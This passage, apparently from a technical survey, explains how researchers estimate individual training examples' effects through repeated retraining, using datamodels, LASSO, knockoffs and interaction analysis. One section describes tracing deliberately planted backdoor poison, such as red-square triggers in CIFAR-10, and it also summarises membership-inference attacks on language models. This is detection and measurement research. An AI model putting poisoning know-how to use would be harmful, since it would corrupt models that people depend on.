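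A simple remedy is to choose the top examples with half of the runs and estimate their effects with the other half. The CIFAR-100 removal test works this way, because the models that showed the drop to 45.4% were not used to choose the pairs. *MUSE* (2025) surveys corrections that don't require a second set of runs. Some shrink the selected estimates, and others compute confidence intervals that account for the selection.

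### Language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the design to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They took about two million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of those documents. The models had about 112 million parameters. The outcome was the share of a document's tokens that the model predicted correctly from the preceding text.

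Including a recipe for pork and wonton soup raised this share by 58 percentage points on the recipe itself. Including one of many nearly identical notices about stock options raised it by less than 4 points, because the model could learn the same wording from the other notices. Some of the hardest documents, such as badly formatted text, also had small effects, because even models trained on them could not predict them.

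These models made 60 passes over their training data and began to overfit after about five. Developers of large language models often make only one pass. The largest known application of the design to language models is closer to this practice. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on a random half of a pool of web documents, and the largest pool held 100 million documents.

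Hayes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which documents a model had trained on. Their attack compares a document's loss under the model with its losses in 128 other runs, some with the document and some without. This would be easy if including a document had a large effect on its own loss. After one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, a trained-on document scored higher than a left-out one in only 55% to 70% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For a model with 140 million parameters that made ten passes, the figure rose from 57% after the first pass to 80% after the last. Repetition therefore accounts for much of the large effects in the 60-pass experiment.

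Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small dataset, takes little enough compute that this experiment can be run on larger models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time drawing from the same 1,500 question-answer pairs and including each pair with probability one half. They estimated each record's effect on itself and on every other record, more than two million effects in all. For records without near-duplicates, the largest effect was on average nine times the second largest, and it was typically the record's effect on itself. They also compared estimates from smaller groups of the 1,000 models and found that the estimates had become stable by 500 models.

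Some recent studies use far fewer runs. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which learn from human choices between two chatbot answers and then score new answers. They trained on 25 random subsets, with each pair of answers included in 20 and left out of 5. The standard error of each effect is about half the standard deviation between runs, which is too large to conclude much about any one pair. They draw conclusions about patterns across tens of thousands of pairs, such as a larger effect where people's preference was already clear. They also assigned whole users to each subset, so a pair's estimate includes the effect of the same user's other pairs.

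*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only two training runs, one on each half of the data, so each record has one model that trained on it and one that did not. The difference between the two models' losses on a single record is a very noisy estimate of the effect of training on it. The average over all records is useful because it equals, in expectation, the gap between the model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data.

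### One particular model

These experiments average over seeds and over which other examples are in the training set, so they do not measure an example's effect on one deployed model. An average effect of 0.5 on a yes-or-no outcome could mean that the example changes the outcome from no to yes in half of all runs and has no effect in the rest. More runs make the average more precise but do not show which half the deployed model belongs to.

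Hayes and colleagues found that, for many individual documents in the training set, the attack's chance of recognizing the document was close to 50%, and the result could flip with the order of the training data or the choice of model under attack. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested the same attack mainly on image classifiers. When they repeated training, the list of examples that the attack identified most confidently differed greatly from run to run, though rankings of all the examples were more stable.

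## Estimating all examples' effects together by regression

A difference in means treats everything else that varied between runs as noise, even though the researcher knows exactly which other examples each run used. Regression makes use of that knowledge. It fits one formula to all the runs at once:

predicted outcome = θ0 + θ1x1 + θ2x2 + ... + θnxn

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the run included example *i* and 0 otherwise, and the coefficient θᵢ is the amount the formula adds to its prediction when the run includes that example. The fitted coefficients minimize the average squared prediction error.

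Suppose six runs on the press-release pages used the training sets {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*c*}, {*a*} and, twice, none of the three pages. The mean outcome is 0.87 with *c* and 0.33 without it, so the difference in means is 0.53, although *c* adds only 0.2. The estimate is too high because, by chance, two of the three runs with *c* also had a copy of the press release (*a* or *b*), compared with one of the three runs without *c*. Regression accounts for the copies and gives *c* a coefficient of exactly 0.2.

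### A wrong formula with the right coefficients

The formula can't describe these pages correctly, because it adds the same amount for *a* whether or not *b* is present, while a second copy adds nothing. Even so, if separate coin tosses decide which examples go into the training set, the best-fitting coefficients are the average treatment effects.

This is because independent tosses make the assignments uncorrelated with one another. When the inputs to a regression are uncorrelated, each coefficient depends only on its own input:

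θi = covariance of xi and the outcome / variance of xi

At an inclusion rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the mean outcome with example *i* and the mean outcome without it. Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves this difference, which is the example's average treatment effect at that rate. This holds even if the outcome is not a linear function of the assignment.

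At a rate of one half, the best formula for the three pages is 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.2*c*. Without *c*, it predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two copies, where the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The coefficients are the correct average effects even though every prediction is off by 0.25. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that the coefficients equal the average effects for any outcome and any rate between 0 and 1. Fixing the size of the subsets instead makes a negligible difference in a large dataset.

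With unlimited runs, regression and the difference in means give the same answer. Regression can be more precise when runs are limited, but a formula with 50,000 coefficients needs more than 50,000 runs to determine them. With fewer runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty on large coefficients. For each target, they chose the coefficients that minimize

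average over runs of (outcome − prediction)² + λ × (|θ1| + |θ2| + ... + |θn|)

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Penalizing absolute values makes many coefficients exactly zero, so the fitted formula is sparse, relying on relatively few examples. Statisticians call this method LASSO. Ilyas and colleagues call the fitted formula a datamodel, and they chose λ separately for each target by checking predictions on 50,000 runs kept out of the fit. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 runs predicted new outcomes worse than a fit to 10,000 runs with a well-chosen λ.

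They trained small image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 at four sizes:

| Share of the training set in each run | Runs | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% |

Each set of runs served 60,000 regressions, one for every test image and every training image. (When the target was itself a training image, the regression used only the runs that had left it out.)

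The outcome was the margin, the score for the correct label minus the highest score for a wrong one. Correctness would have been a poor outcome because the models classified more than 30% of the test images either correctly in every run or incorrectly in every run, while the margin still varied for those images. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 200 models on the same subset and found that the margins had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which suits a squared-error fit.

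*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* tested its datamodels on new random halves of the training set, training 100 models on each half and averaging their margins. The predictions correlated with these averages at above 0.99. This is striking for a formula that takes no image data as input, but the way the correlation was measured raises it. It pools many test images, some of which have high margins whatever the subset, and averaging over 100 models removes most of the noise from seeds.

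A comparison of estimators gives a more sobering picture. It uses rank correlations between predicted and actual outcomes, averaged over the test images:

| Method | Outcome | Runs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Right or wrong | 25,000 | 0.028 |
| Difference in means | Right or wrong | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| Difference in means | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 |
| LASSO | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 |

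Individual runs are noisy, so even a perfect formula for the expected margin would probably score well below 1 here. LASSO clearly did better than the difference in means on the same runs, but measuring margins instead of correctness helped even more.

Saunshi and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a linear formula works. They measure how similar the outcomes are for pairs of random training sets that share some examples. If the outcomes are very similar, interactions between examples can't account for much of the outcome, and they prove a bound on how much. The similarity score was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 test images. But the score is also high when the margin is large and barely changes between subsets, because a constant counts as linear. The evidence is weakest for images near the boundary between two labels, where the score was low.

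### Predicting what happens when chosen examples are removed

A datamodel predicts that removing a group of examples lowers the outcome by the sum of their coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For each test image, they removed the training images with the largest coefficients and retrained 20 times to find how many removals brought the average margin below zero, meaning the model typically got the image wrong.

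For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to flip the model's prediction. (Another passage of the paper gives the number as 250 or fewer.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough, compared with more than 600 when the removals were chosen with the best of the other attribution methods. These numbers are estimates. Retraining with the estimated number of images removed flipped only 67% of the test images, and adding 20% to each estimate raised the share to 92%.

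They also compared predicted and actual changes in the margin for groups of 10 to 1,280 images, including groups that other methods had picked. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, a collection of satellite photographs. Groups of up to 10,240 images gave noisier results, but the correlation remained high.

These predictions are extrapolations because the datamodel was fitted to very different training sets. Each was a random half of 25,000 images, while removing 200 images from the full set leaves 49,800. The chance that a random half leaves out all of a particular 200 images is also less than one in 10^60, so the fit included no comparable case. Guarantees about average effects don't cover such a case, and only retraining can show whether the predictions hold.

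The extrapolation can go wrong when the training set contains copies of a page. If any one of *k* copies is enough to produce a behaviour, each copy has a coefficient of (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹. The datamodel then predicts a fall of *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ when all the copies are removed, but the true fall is 1.

| Inclusion rate | Predicted fall, 2 copies | Predicted fall, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
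| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |

A rate of one half is exactly right for pairs, but it is useless for groups of ten, where a rate of about 0.2 works much better. Even for pairs, a regression fitted at a rate of one half wrongly predicts that removing one copy from the full set lowers the outcome by 0.5.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation with overlapping groups of data points. Formulas fitted to small subsets were better at predicting the effect of removing large groups, while formulas fitted to large subsets were better for small groups. Their example is an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. When most of the data is present, enough similar photographs always remain that no single one matters. A smaller subset sometimes leaves out nearly all of them, so the regression can detect their effect and divide it among them.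 But small subsets also produce less accurate models. At 10%, the datamodel describes classifiers that are right 72% of the time, compared with 93% for the full training set.

### Varying the inclusion rate

To estimate the AME averaged over several inclusion rates, Lin and colleagues draw a new rate for each run, choosing from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 when they train from scratch. All the examples in a run share that rate, so their assignments are dependent.

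Suppose the rate for each run is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Each page is in half of the runs overall, but if *a* is in a run, the rate was probably 0.8, and the chance that *b* is also in the run is 68%. Runs with page *c* therefore tend to include more of the other pages too. The difference in means for *c* is 0.56 instead of 0.2, because runs with *c* are more likely to have a copy of the press release. The researcher has introduced a confounder by varying the rate.

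Lin and colleagues remove the problem by changing the numbers that go into the regression. In place of 1 and 0, example *i* gets

Xi = 1 / (√v × p) if the run includes it
Xi = −1 / (√v × (1 − p)) if the run leaves it out

where *p* is that run's rate and *v* is the average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) over the possible rates. At a rate of 0.2, apart from the constant √*v*, the values are 5 and −1.25. At 0.8 they are 1.25 and −5.

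The proof that this works is short:

1. At any given rate, the average of Xi is *p* × 1/*p* − (1 − *p*) × 1/(1 − *p*) = 0, apart from the constant. Knowing the rate, or which other examples are in the run, therefore gives no information about the average value of Xi. The inputs are uncorrelated again, and each coefficient is the average of Xi × outcome divided by the variance of Xi.
2. Dividing by √*v* makes the variance equal to 1, so the coefficient is simply the average of Xi × outcome.
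3. At a given rate, this average is the mean outcome with example *i* minus the mean outcome without it, divided by √*v*. The probability of each case cancels the *p* or 1 − *p* in the denominator.
4. Averaging over the rates gives AME/√*v*. Multiplying the coefficient by √*v* recovers the AME.

For the three pages, this correctly gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The rescaling also gives every rate equal weight. With ones and zeros, even a regression that allowed for differences between the rates would give more weight to rates near one half, where the assignments vary most.

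With this repair, a few runs can dominate the fit when rates are extreme. At a rate of 0.001, for example, an included example gets a value proportional to 1,000. The Shapley value requires every rate between 0 and 1, which makes *v* infinite, so Lin and colleagues exclude a small range at each end, which introduces a small bias.

### How many runs sparsity saves

If only *k* of the *n* examples have a non-zero AME, LASSO can estimate all the effects from on the order of *k* log *n* runs. Lin and colleagues show that, with a suitable λ, the overall error after *m* runs is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(*k* log *n* / *m*). The best earlier method for Shapley values needed on the order of *n* log log *n* runs.

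The improvement comes from *n* appearing only inside a logarithm, which would grow by less than two thirds if the number of examples rose from 50,000 to 50 million. But the constant factor is not small. With 50 poisoned images among 50,000, *k* log *n* is about 780 (using base-2 logarithms), and one of their experiments used 16 times as many runs, or about 12,500.

### Knockoffs and planted poison

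LASSO gives some irrelevant examples a non-zero coefficient by chance. To filter these out, Lin and colleagues use *knockoffs*. For each example in each run, they record a second coin toss that has the same inclusion rate but no effect on training. The regression then includes both the real assignments and these fake ones. If an example has no effect, its real and fake coefficients are equally likely to be the larger.

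Each example's score is its real coefficient minus its fake one, counting negative coefficients as zero. Suppose 40 examples score 0.1 or more and two score −0.1 or less. The two low scores suggest that about two of the 40 high scores are also due to chance, a false-discovery rate of 5%. One can then raise the threshold until the estimated rate is acceptable. Lin and colleagues usually set it high enough that no low scores remained. Their formal guarantee is uninformative at this setting, because it concerns a modified rate that is then zero whichever examples the method picks, so the evidence that the filter works comes from experiments.

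These experiments used deliberately poisoned training data, so the right answer was known. In CIFAR10-50, 50 training images were given a small red square and a label of the attacker's choice. The model then put that label on test images with a red square. For each such error, the method had to find the 50 images. *Precision* is the share of the selected examples that were poisoned, and *recall* is the share of the poisoned examples that the method selected.

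| Experiment | Poisoned | How each model was trained | Runs (about) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-50 | 50 of 50,000 images | From scratch | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR10-50 | 50 of 50,000 images | Fine-tuning | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR10-20 | 20 of 49,970 images | From scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR10-20 | 20 of 49,970 images | Fine-tuning | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
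| ImageNet | 5 of 5,025 groups of web pages | Fine-tuning | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 11 of 1,000 groups of users | Fine-tuning | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The method rarely flags a clean image as poisoned, but it can miss nearly half of the poisoned ones. It also distinguishes between attacks. When three different triggers were planted in the same training set, it found the training images that planted the trigger in each test image, with a precision of at least 96%. A method that looks for unusual training images grouped all three kinds of poisoned images together, along with many clean images.

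Varying the sampling rate seems to have been important. At a fixed rate of one half, recall on CIFAR10-50 fell to 3.2%. That test used only half as many runs, which may explain part of the drop, but the main reason is probably that a random half of the data still contains enough poisoned images to cause the error. No single rate suited every dataset. Even within CIFAR10-20, one error was easier to trace at 0.4 and another at 0.6.

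LASSO also helped. Without knockoffs, and with thresholds set so that both methods had the same recall, its precision was 88% on CIFAR10-50, compared with 29% for the difference in means, and 98% on the Amazon reviews, compared with 6%. The difference in means did better in one experiment, a subtler attack on a small training set, where its precision was 100% and LASSO's was 84%.

To save time, Lin and colleagues started the fine-tuned runs from the model trained on all the data and trained it briefly on each subset. This cut the time per run from 108.5 to 7.9 seconds, but the "left-out" examples had already shaped the starting model, as in Feldman and Zhang's failed shortcut. These runs therefore measure how well a model keeps or loses a behaviour it has already learned. Fine-tuning still found the poison on CIFAR10-50, but on CIFAR10-20, with the same 2,500 runs, recall was 0.8% with fine-tuning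 and 58.8% with training from scratch.

### When few examples matter and when many do

Planted poison is the best case for LASSO, because the experimenter has ensured that a few examples cause the behaviour. Sparsity is also plausible for rare test images. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, most of the affected test images depended strongly on a single training image. Sparsity is much less plausible for the photograph of a plane against a blue sky, or for accuracy on a whole test set, to which nearly every training example may contribute a little.

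*LMD3* (2024) points out that attribution research usually assumes a small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour, and it analyses the training corpus directly without making that assumption. *STRIDE* (2026) defends the assumption, reporting that a small fraction of the training examples accounted for most of the influence on a target across several datasets. Sparse LASSO coefficients can't show whether the assumption holds, because the penalty would make them sparse even if the true effects were spread widely.

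Saunshi and colleagues work out exactly what the penalty does when runs are unlimited and coin tosses decide the assignments. It moves every effect toward zero by

λ / (2p(1 − p))

and sets any effect smaller than this to zero. At a rate of one half the amount is 2λ. With λ = 0.01, an effect of 0.50 becomes 0.48, and an effect of 0.01 disappears. If 1,000 examples each raise the margin by 0.01, they raise it by 10 in total, and the datamodel gives every one of them a coefficient of zero. More runs would not help unless λ also came down. LASSO users do normally lower λ as they get more runs, but with any realistic number, many small effects remain below the threshold.

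Ilyas and colleagues looked for hidden effects of this kind by removing up to 2,560 random training images (5% of the training set) with a coefficient of zero. The margin hardly changed. This is some evidence against hidden effects in groups of that size, but positive and negative effects could have cancelled out in a random selection. The test also can't rule out an effect that appears only when far more of these images are missing.

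Lin and colleagues extended their guarantee to cases where the remaining effects are small but not zero. The error bound is then at least roughly the sum of the remaining effects divided by the square root of *k*. Suppose 50 examples have large effects and the other 49,950 have effects of 0.001 each. The remaining effects sum to about 50, and dividing by the square root of 50 gives a bound of at least about 7. In their setting no effect can be larger than 1, so this bound is uninformative. LASSO might still find the 50 large effects, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

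### Getting more from each run

Clinical trials have a similar problem with noise. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, patients' results differ mostly because of their age and initial blood pressure. In a method called covariate adjustment, statisticians predict each patient's result from such facts, subtract the prediction, and compare what remains between the two groups. Because a coin toss assigned patients to the groups, the comparison stays valid even if the prediction is poor, but a good prediction makes it more precise.

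For the effect of one training example, the assignments of all the other examples can play the part of age. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use this idea for a family of quantities that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values. They fit a simple function *f* that predicts the outcome from the assignment, calculate each example's effect in *f* exactly, and then correct it using the prediction errors. For coin tosses at a fixed rate, the estimate is essentially

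effect of i in f + (mean error in runs with i − mean error in runs without i)

where the error is the outcome minus the prediction of *f*. If *f* misses part of an example's effect, that part shows up in the errors and the correction restores it. The estimate is unbiased as long as *f* comes from different runs than the correction. To avoid wasting runs, Witter and colleagues divide them into ten parts, correct on each part with a function fitted to the other nine, and average the results.

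The noise now depends on the size of *f*'s errors. If *f* explains three quarters of the variance between runs, a quarter as many runs give the same precision. A LASSO datamodel could serve as *f*, and the correction would undo its shrinkage. In the example with 1,000 effects of 0.01, each corrected estimate would be right on average but still too noisy to distinguish from zero. Their average, however, could show an effect that was not visible in the LASSO coefficients.

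Witter and colleagues tested the method on a different problem, estimating how a model's prediction depends on the features of its input. With 40 evaluations per feature, the version with decision trees for *f* had less than a third of the average error of the best earlier method for Shapley values. The gain may not carry over fully to retraining. Forty runs per example would mean two million runs for CIFAR-10, and the tree version did worse than older methods with few evaluations. Retraining also adds noise from the seed, which no function of the assignment can predict. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses decision trees, which can represent interactions between examples, to extend datamodels on CIFAR-10 beyond a linear formula.

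Other recent methods need fewer training runs because they make stronger assumptions. STRIDE measures how the loss on a target changes when whole subsets are removed, then solves for the individual effects with compressive sensing, a technique closely related to LASSO. It assumes that the effects are sparse and that the effect of a subset is the sum of its members' effects. The second assumption fails for copies of the same example. *Local Shapley* (2026) calculates Shapley values using only the training points relevant to a given prediction, which can make the problem much smaller if one can tell which points are relevant before retraining.

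*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes training a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, which took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors. A second network then learns from the results to predict the effect of a group of examples from their text, so the same training runs can be reused for future questions. Unlike a datamodel, which has coefficients only for examples in the original pool, this network can score a new example without any retraining. But the new example was never randomly included in or excluded from training, so its score is a prediction from similar text rather than an estimate from a randomized comparison.

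## How effects differ across targets, datasets, seeds and model sizes

Page *a* of the press release has an average treatment effect of 0.5 at an inclusion rate of one half, but its effect in any one training set is either 1 or 0, depending on its copy *b*. These two values are conditional effects. In full, the conditional effect of example *i* is

Effect(i | target, S, seed, size) = Y(S + i, seed) − Y(S, seed)

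where both runs use the same seed and model size, and Y measures the same target in both.

The average treatment effect is the mean of this quantity over random sets S and over seeds, so it hides differences between datasets and between seeds. It hides differences between targets only if the outcome is itself an average, such as accuracy on a test set. Differences between model sizes are usually unmeasured rather than averaged out, because most studies retrain at a single size.

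Averaging over targets can hide large effects on individual targets. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so raising the accuracy on only one of them by 0.15 raises overall accuracy by 0.000015. Effects can also cancel. A page that makes a correct answer 30 percentage points more likely on one question and 30 points less likely on another has an average effect of zero across the two.

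### Interactions between examples

The pairwise interaction measures how much the effect of one example depends on another. It is a difference of differences:

Interaction(i, j) = [U(S + i + j) − U(S + j)] − [U(S + i) − U(S)]

The first bracket is the effect of *i* when *j* is present, and the second is its effect when *j* is absent. For the two copies of the press release, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. A negative interaction between two helpful examples indicates redundancy. A positive one means their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, as when one page names a book's author, another gives the author's birthplace, and the target question requires both facts.

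Harmonic analysis splits the outcome into a part due to single examples and a part due to interactions. At an inclusion rate of one half, write +1 for a page in the training set and −1 for a page left out. The outcome for the three pages is then exactly

U = 0.85 + 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.1c − 0.25ab

The terms are uncorrelated over random training sets, so the variance of U is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The single-page terms contribute 0.135 and the pair term contributes 0.0625, so a linear formula can capture at most 68% of the variance, however many runs there are. Saunshi and colleagues use this kind of expansion for any outcome and any inclusion rate, with one term for every possible set of examples.

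They also found a way to measure the interactions without fitting a coefficient for each example. They draw a random training set, then make a second one by keeping each example's status with probability ρ and tossing its coin again otherwise. The expected product of the two outcomes is

h(ρ) = B0 + B1ρ + B2ρ² + ...

where B0 is the squared mean, B1 is the sum of the squared coefficients for single examples, B2 is the same sum for pairs, and so on. For the three pages, h(ρ) is 0.7225 + 0.135ρ + 0.0625ρ². Measuring h at a few values of ρ and fitting a curve gives B0 and B1, and the rest of h(1) comes from interactions. The number of runs this takes does not depend on the number of examples.

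Saunshi and colleagues applied the method to a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, training 12,000 models on random halves for each of three values of ρ. For almost half of 1,000 test images, interactions made up less than 10% of h(1). A large mean can make an outcome look linear by this measure, as it can by their similarity score. In the three-page example, interactions make up 7% of h(1) but 32% of the variance.

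Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.5, and each of two similar training images adds 3 to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. One image raises the probability to 0.953, and both raise it to 0.998. The interaction is about −0.41 on the probability scale and zero on the log-odds scale. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may be why datamodels work well with margins, which behave much like log-odds. They also analyze a model that gets a test image right whenever it has trained on more than half of a set of related images. If the inclusion rate is above one half, the effect of removing a large group of those images on the probability of a correct answer can be exponentially larger than the sum of their separate effects.

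### The cost of finding interactions

With 4,000 runs, an inclusion rate of one half and a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error of a single example's effect is at most about 0.016. Estimating an interaction means comparing four groups of about 1,000 runs instead of two groups of about 2,000, so its standard error is at most √(4 × 0.25/1,000), or about 0.032. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a single effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

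Searching for interactions is harder still, because 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs. Even if no pair interacted, noise would put the largest estimate about six standard errors from zero, or 0.2, compared with about 0.07 for the 50,000 single effects. A search therefore couldn't distinguish a true interaction of 0.1 from the false ones, although a researcher who had picked that pair in advance would probably detect it.

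One solution is to assume that few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* does this on CIFAR-10 and reports redundancy among very similar training images and positive interactions between images of different classes. Another is to calculate interactions from the model instead of estimating them from runs. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a pairwise term to a standard approximation and uses it to explain why the sum of individual effects underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples.

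A third option is to include or exclude whole groups of examples, which leaves far fewer pairs. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task with 24 groups that were bound to interact strongly. A small language model had to apply a sequence of additions, such as +4 and then +7. Groups that taught the same addition could replace one another, while groups that taught different additions were useful only together.

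Even 24 groups have more than 16 million subsets, and their interactions can involve many groups at once. Heidari and colleagues therefore looked for a compact formula. If any one of ten copies is enough to produce a behaviour, the outcome is

1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)...(1 − x10)

where each *x* is 1 if the copy is present and 0 if not. Multiplied out, this has 1,023 terms, one for every combination of copies, but as a product it is short. Heidari and colleagues fit a sum of a few such products, and also a related formula that links the groups in a chain. They trained a model from scratch on each of 1,024 subsets, fitted several formulas to the results, and compared their errors:

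| Formula | Error on new subsets | Error when removing every group that taught one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Linear plus pairs | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Selected terms of up to three groups | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Chain | 0.071 | 1.395 |

The two columns use different scales. The formula with selected terms made much better predictions for random subsets than the linear formula did, but its error on the removal test was more than twice as large.

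The advantage was smaller on a task with less built-in structure. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the open language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of examples about sports and music, the linear formula explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes. The formula with added pairs explained 57%, and the sum of products explained 67%. The linear formula therefore explained most of the variance that the best formula did, at least for groups of examples.

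### Effects that change with the seed

An example's effect can also change from one seed to the next. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this variation on training sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, which were small enough to leave out each image in turn. They trained ten times with each image and ten times without it, and measured the loss on each test image at the last five checkpoints of every run. They then tested whether each training image's mean effect on each test image differed from zero.

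A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true mean effect were zero, so a high p-value means that noise could explain the result. These are the averages over all pairs for a small two-layer network:

| Training images | What the seed changed | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Starting values | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits | Order of the examples | 0.025 |
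| CIFAR-10 | Starting values | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of the examples | 0.487 |

Starting values caused more variation than the order of the examples did. Larger networks were also noisier. On the digits, when only the order changed, adding a third layer raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370. The average was 0.786 for a vision transformer, a more complex type of network.

The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests the test overstates the noise. One possible reason is that it compares every run that included the image with every run that did not, even when their starting values differed. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs with stable effects in most settings, and they recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs.

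Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that leave-one-out effects can be real even when they are tiny compared with the differences between seeds. They trained a small network on measurements of concrete, retrained it with single examples removed, and compared the outputs with the predictions of a method that does not retrain. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds per example.

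### When the spread changes and the mean does not

Averaging over seeds can also hide a large effect. Suppose every run gives an outcome of 0.5 when a certain example is in the training set, but half the runs give 0 and half give 1 when that example is removed. The average effect is zero, even though removing the example changes the outcome of every run by 0.5.

To capture such effects, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare whole distributions. Let X be the outcome of a run on the full training set and Y the outcome of a run without example *i*, each with a random seed. They define the example's distributional influence as a measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y, and give three versions:

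- Mean influence: E(X) − E(Y)
- Variance-increase influence: Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence: W2(X, Y)

When both lists of outcomes come from the same number of runs, the Wasserstein distance W2 is the square root of the average squared gap between outcomes of the same rank. In the example above, the mean influence is 0, the variance-increase influence is 0.25, and the Wasserstein influence is 0.5.

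Removing training examples can also change how much a trained network's predictions vary from run to run while barely changing their average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted curves to a small set of points and measured how removing each point affected predictions at a chosen input. The point whose removal shifted the average most was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence, which measures the change in the whole distribution of predictions. Removing that second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal would reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining without those images confirmed this. A developer could remove such images to make training more repeatable.

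They also tested how often the measures disagree. They made 20 training sets, each missing a random 10% of the data, trained 50 models on each, and ranked the removed groups by each kind of influence. The top 10% of the mean and Wasserstein rankings overlapped by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on the digits. For the mean and variance rankings, the overlap was only 8% and 11%. The top 10% is two of the 20 groups, and unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average. The mean ranking was therefore almost no help in finding the groups that change the variance most. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since 50 runs give only a rough estimate of a variance.

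### From small models to large ones

Retraining a large language model thousands of times costs too much, so researchers often measure effects in a small model and assume they carry over to the large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption with language models of about 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten kinds of data, including Wikipedia, books and web text chosen by selection algorithms. They then measured the loss on six test sets to see whether the kinds of data that helped small models also helped the largest ones.

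Changes in training data generally affected small and large models similarly. Their losses correlated strongly across the ten kinds of data, even when the small model had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less computation than the largest. This was true even on some tests where the small model answered no better than chance, which suggests that its loss can respond to the data before its answers improve. With 370 times less computation, the correlation remained high on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Results on single questions were also less predictable than averages. Small and large models agreed on the great majority of individual questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but agreed less well on those in SQuAD.

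Each treatment in this experiment is an entire kind of data, and one of the ten was text chosen to make the model worse. Contrasts this large are easier to reproduce at another model size than the effect of one page. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 came closer to testing the effects of individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues chose four test images and removed various sets of training images, such as some of the ones most similar to the test image. The margins of a narrow network and one eight times as wide rose and fell together across the different removals.

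One study used TRAK, a method based on a trained model's gradients, to estimate the effects of individual training images in image classifiers of different sizes. It then tested how well these estimates predicted the losses of the largest classifier when trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the average rank correlation was 0.21 using estimates from the largest classifier and 0.19 using estimates from one 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the predictions became much less accurate only when the small model was more than 1,000 times smaller. Small models were therefore nearly as useful as large ones for this method, but with a correlation of only about 0.2, the true effects could still differ considerably between sizes.

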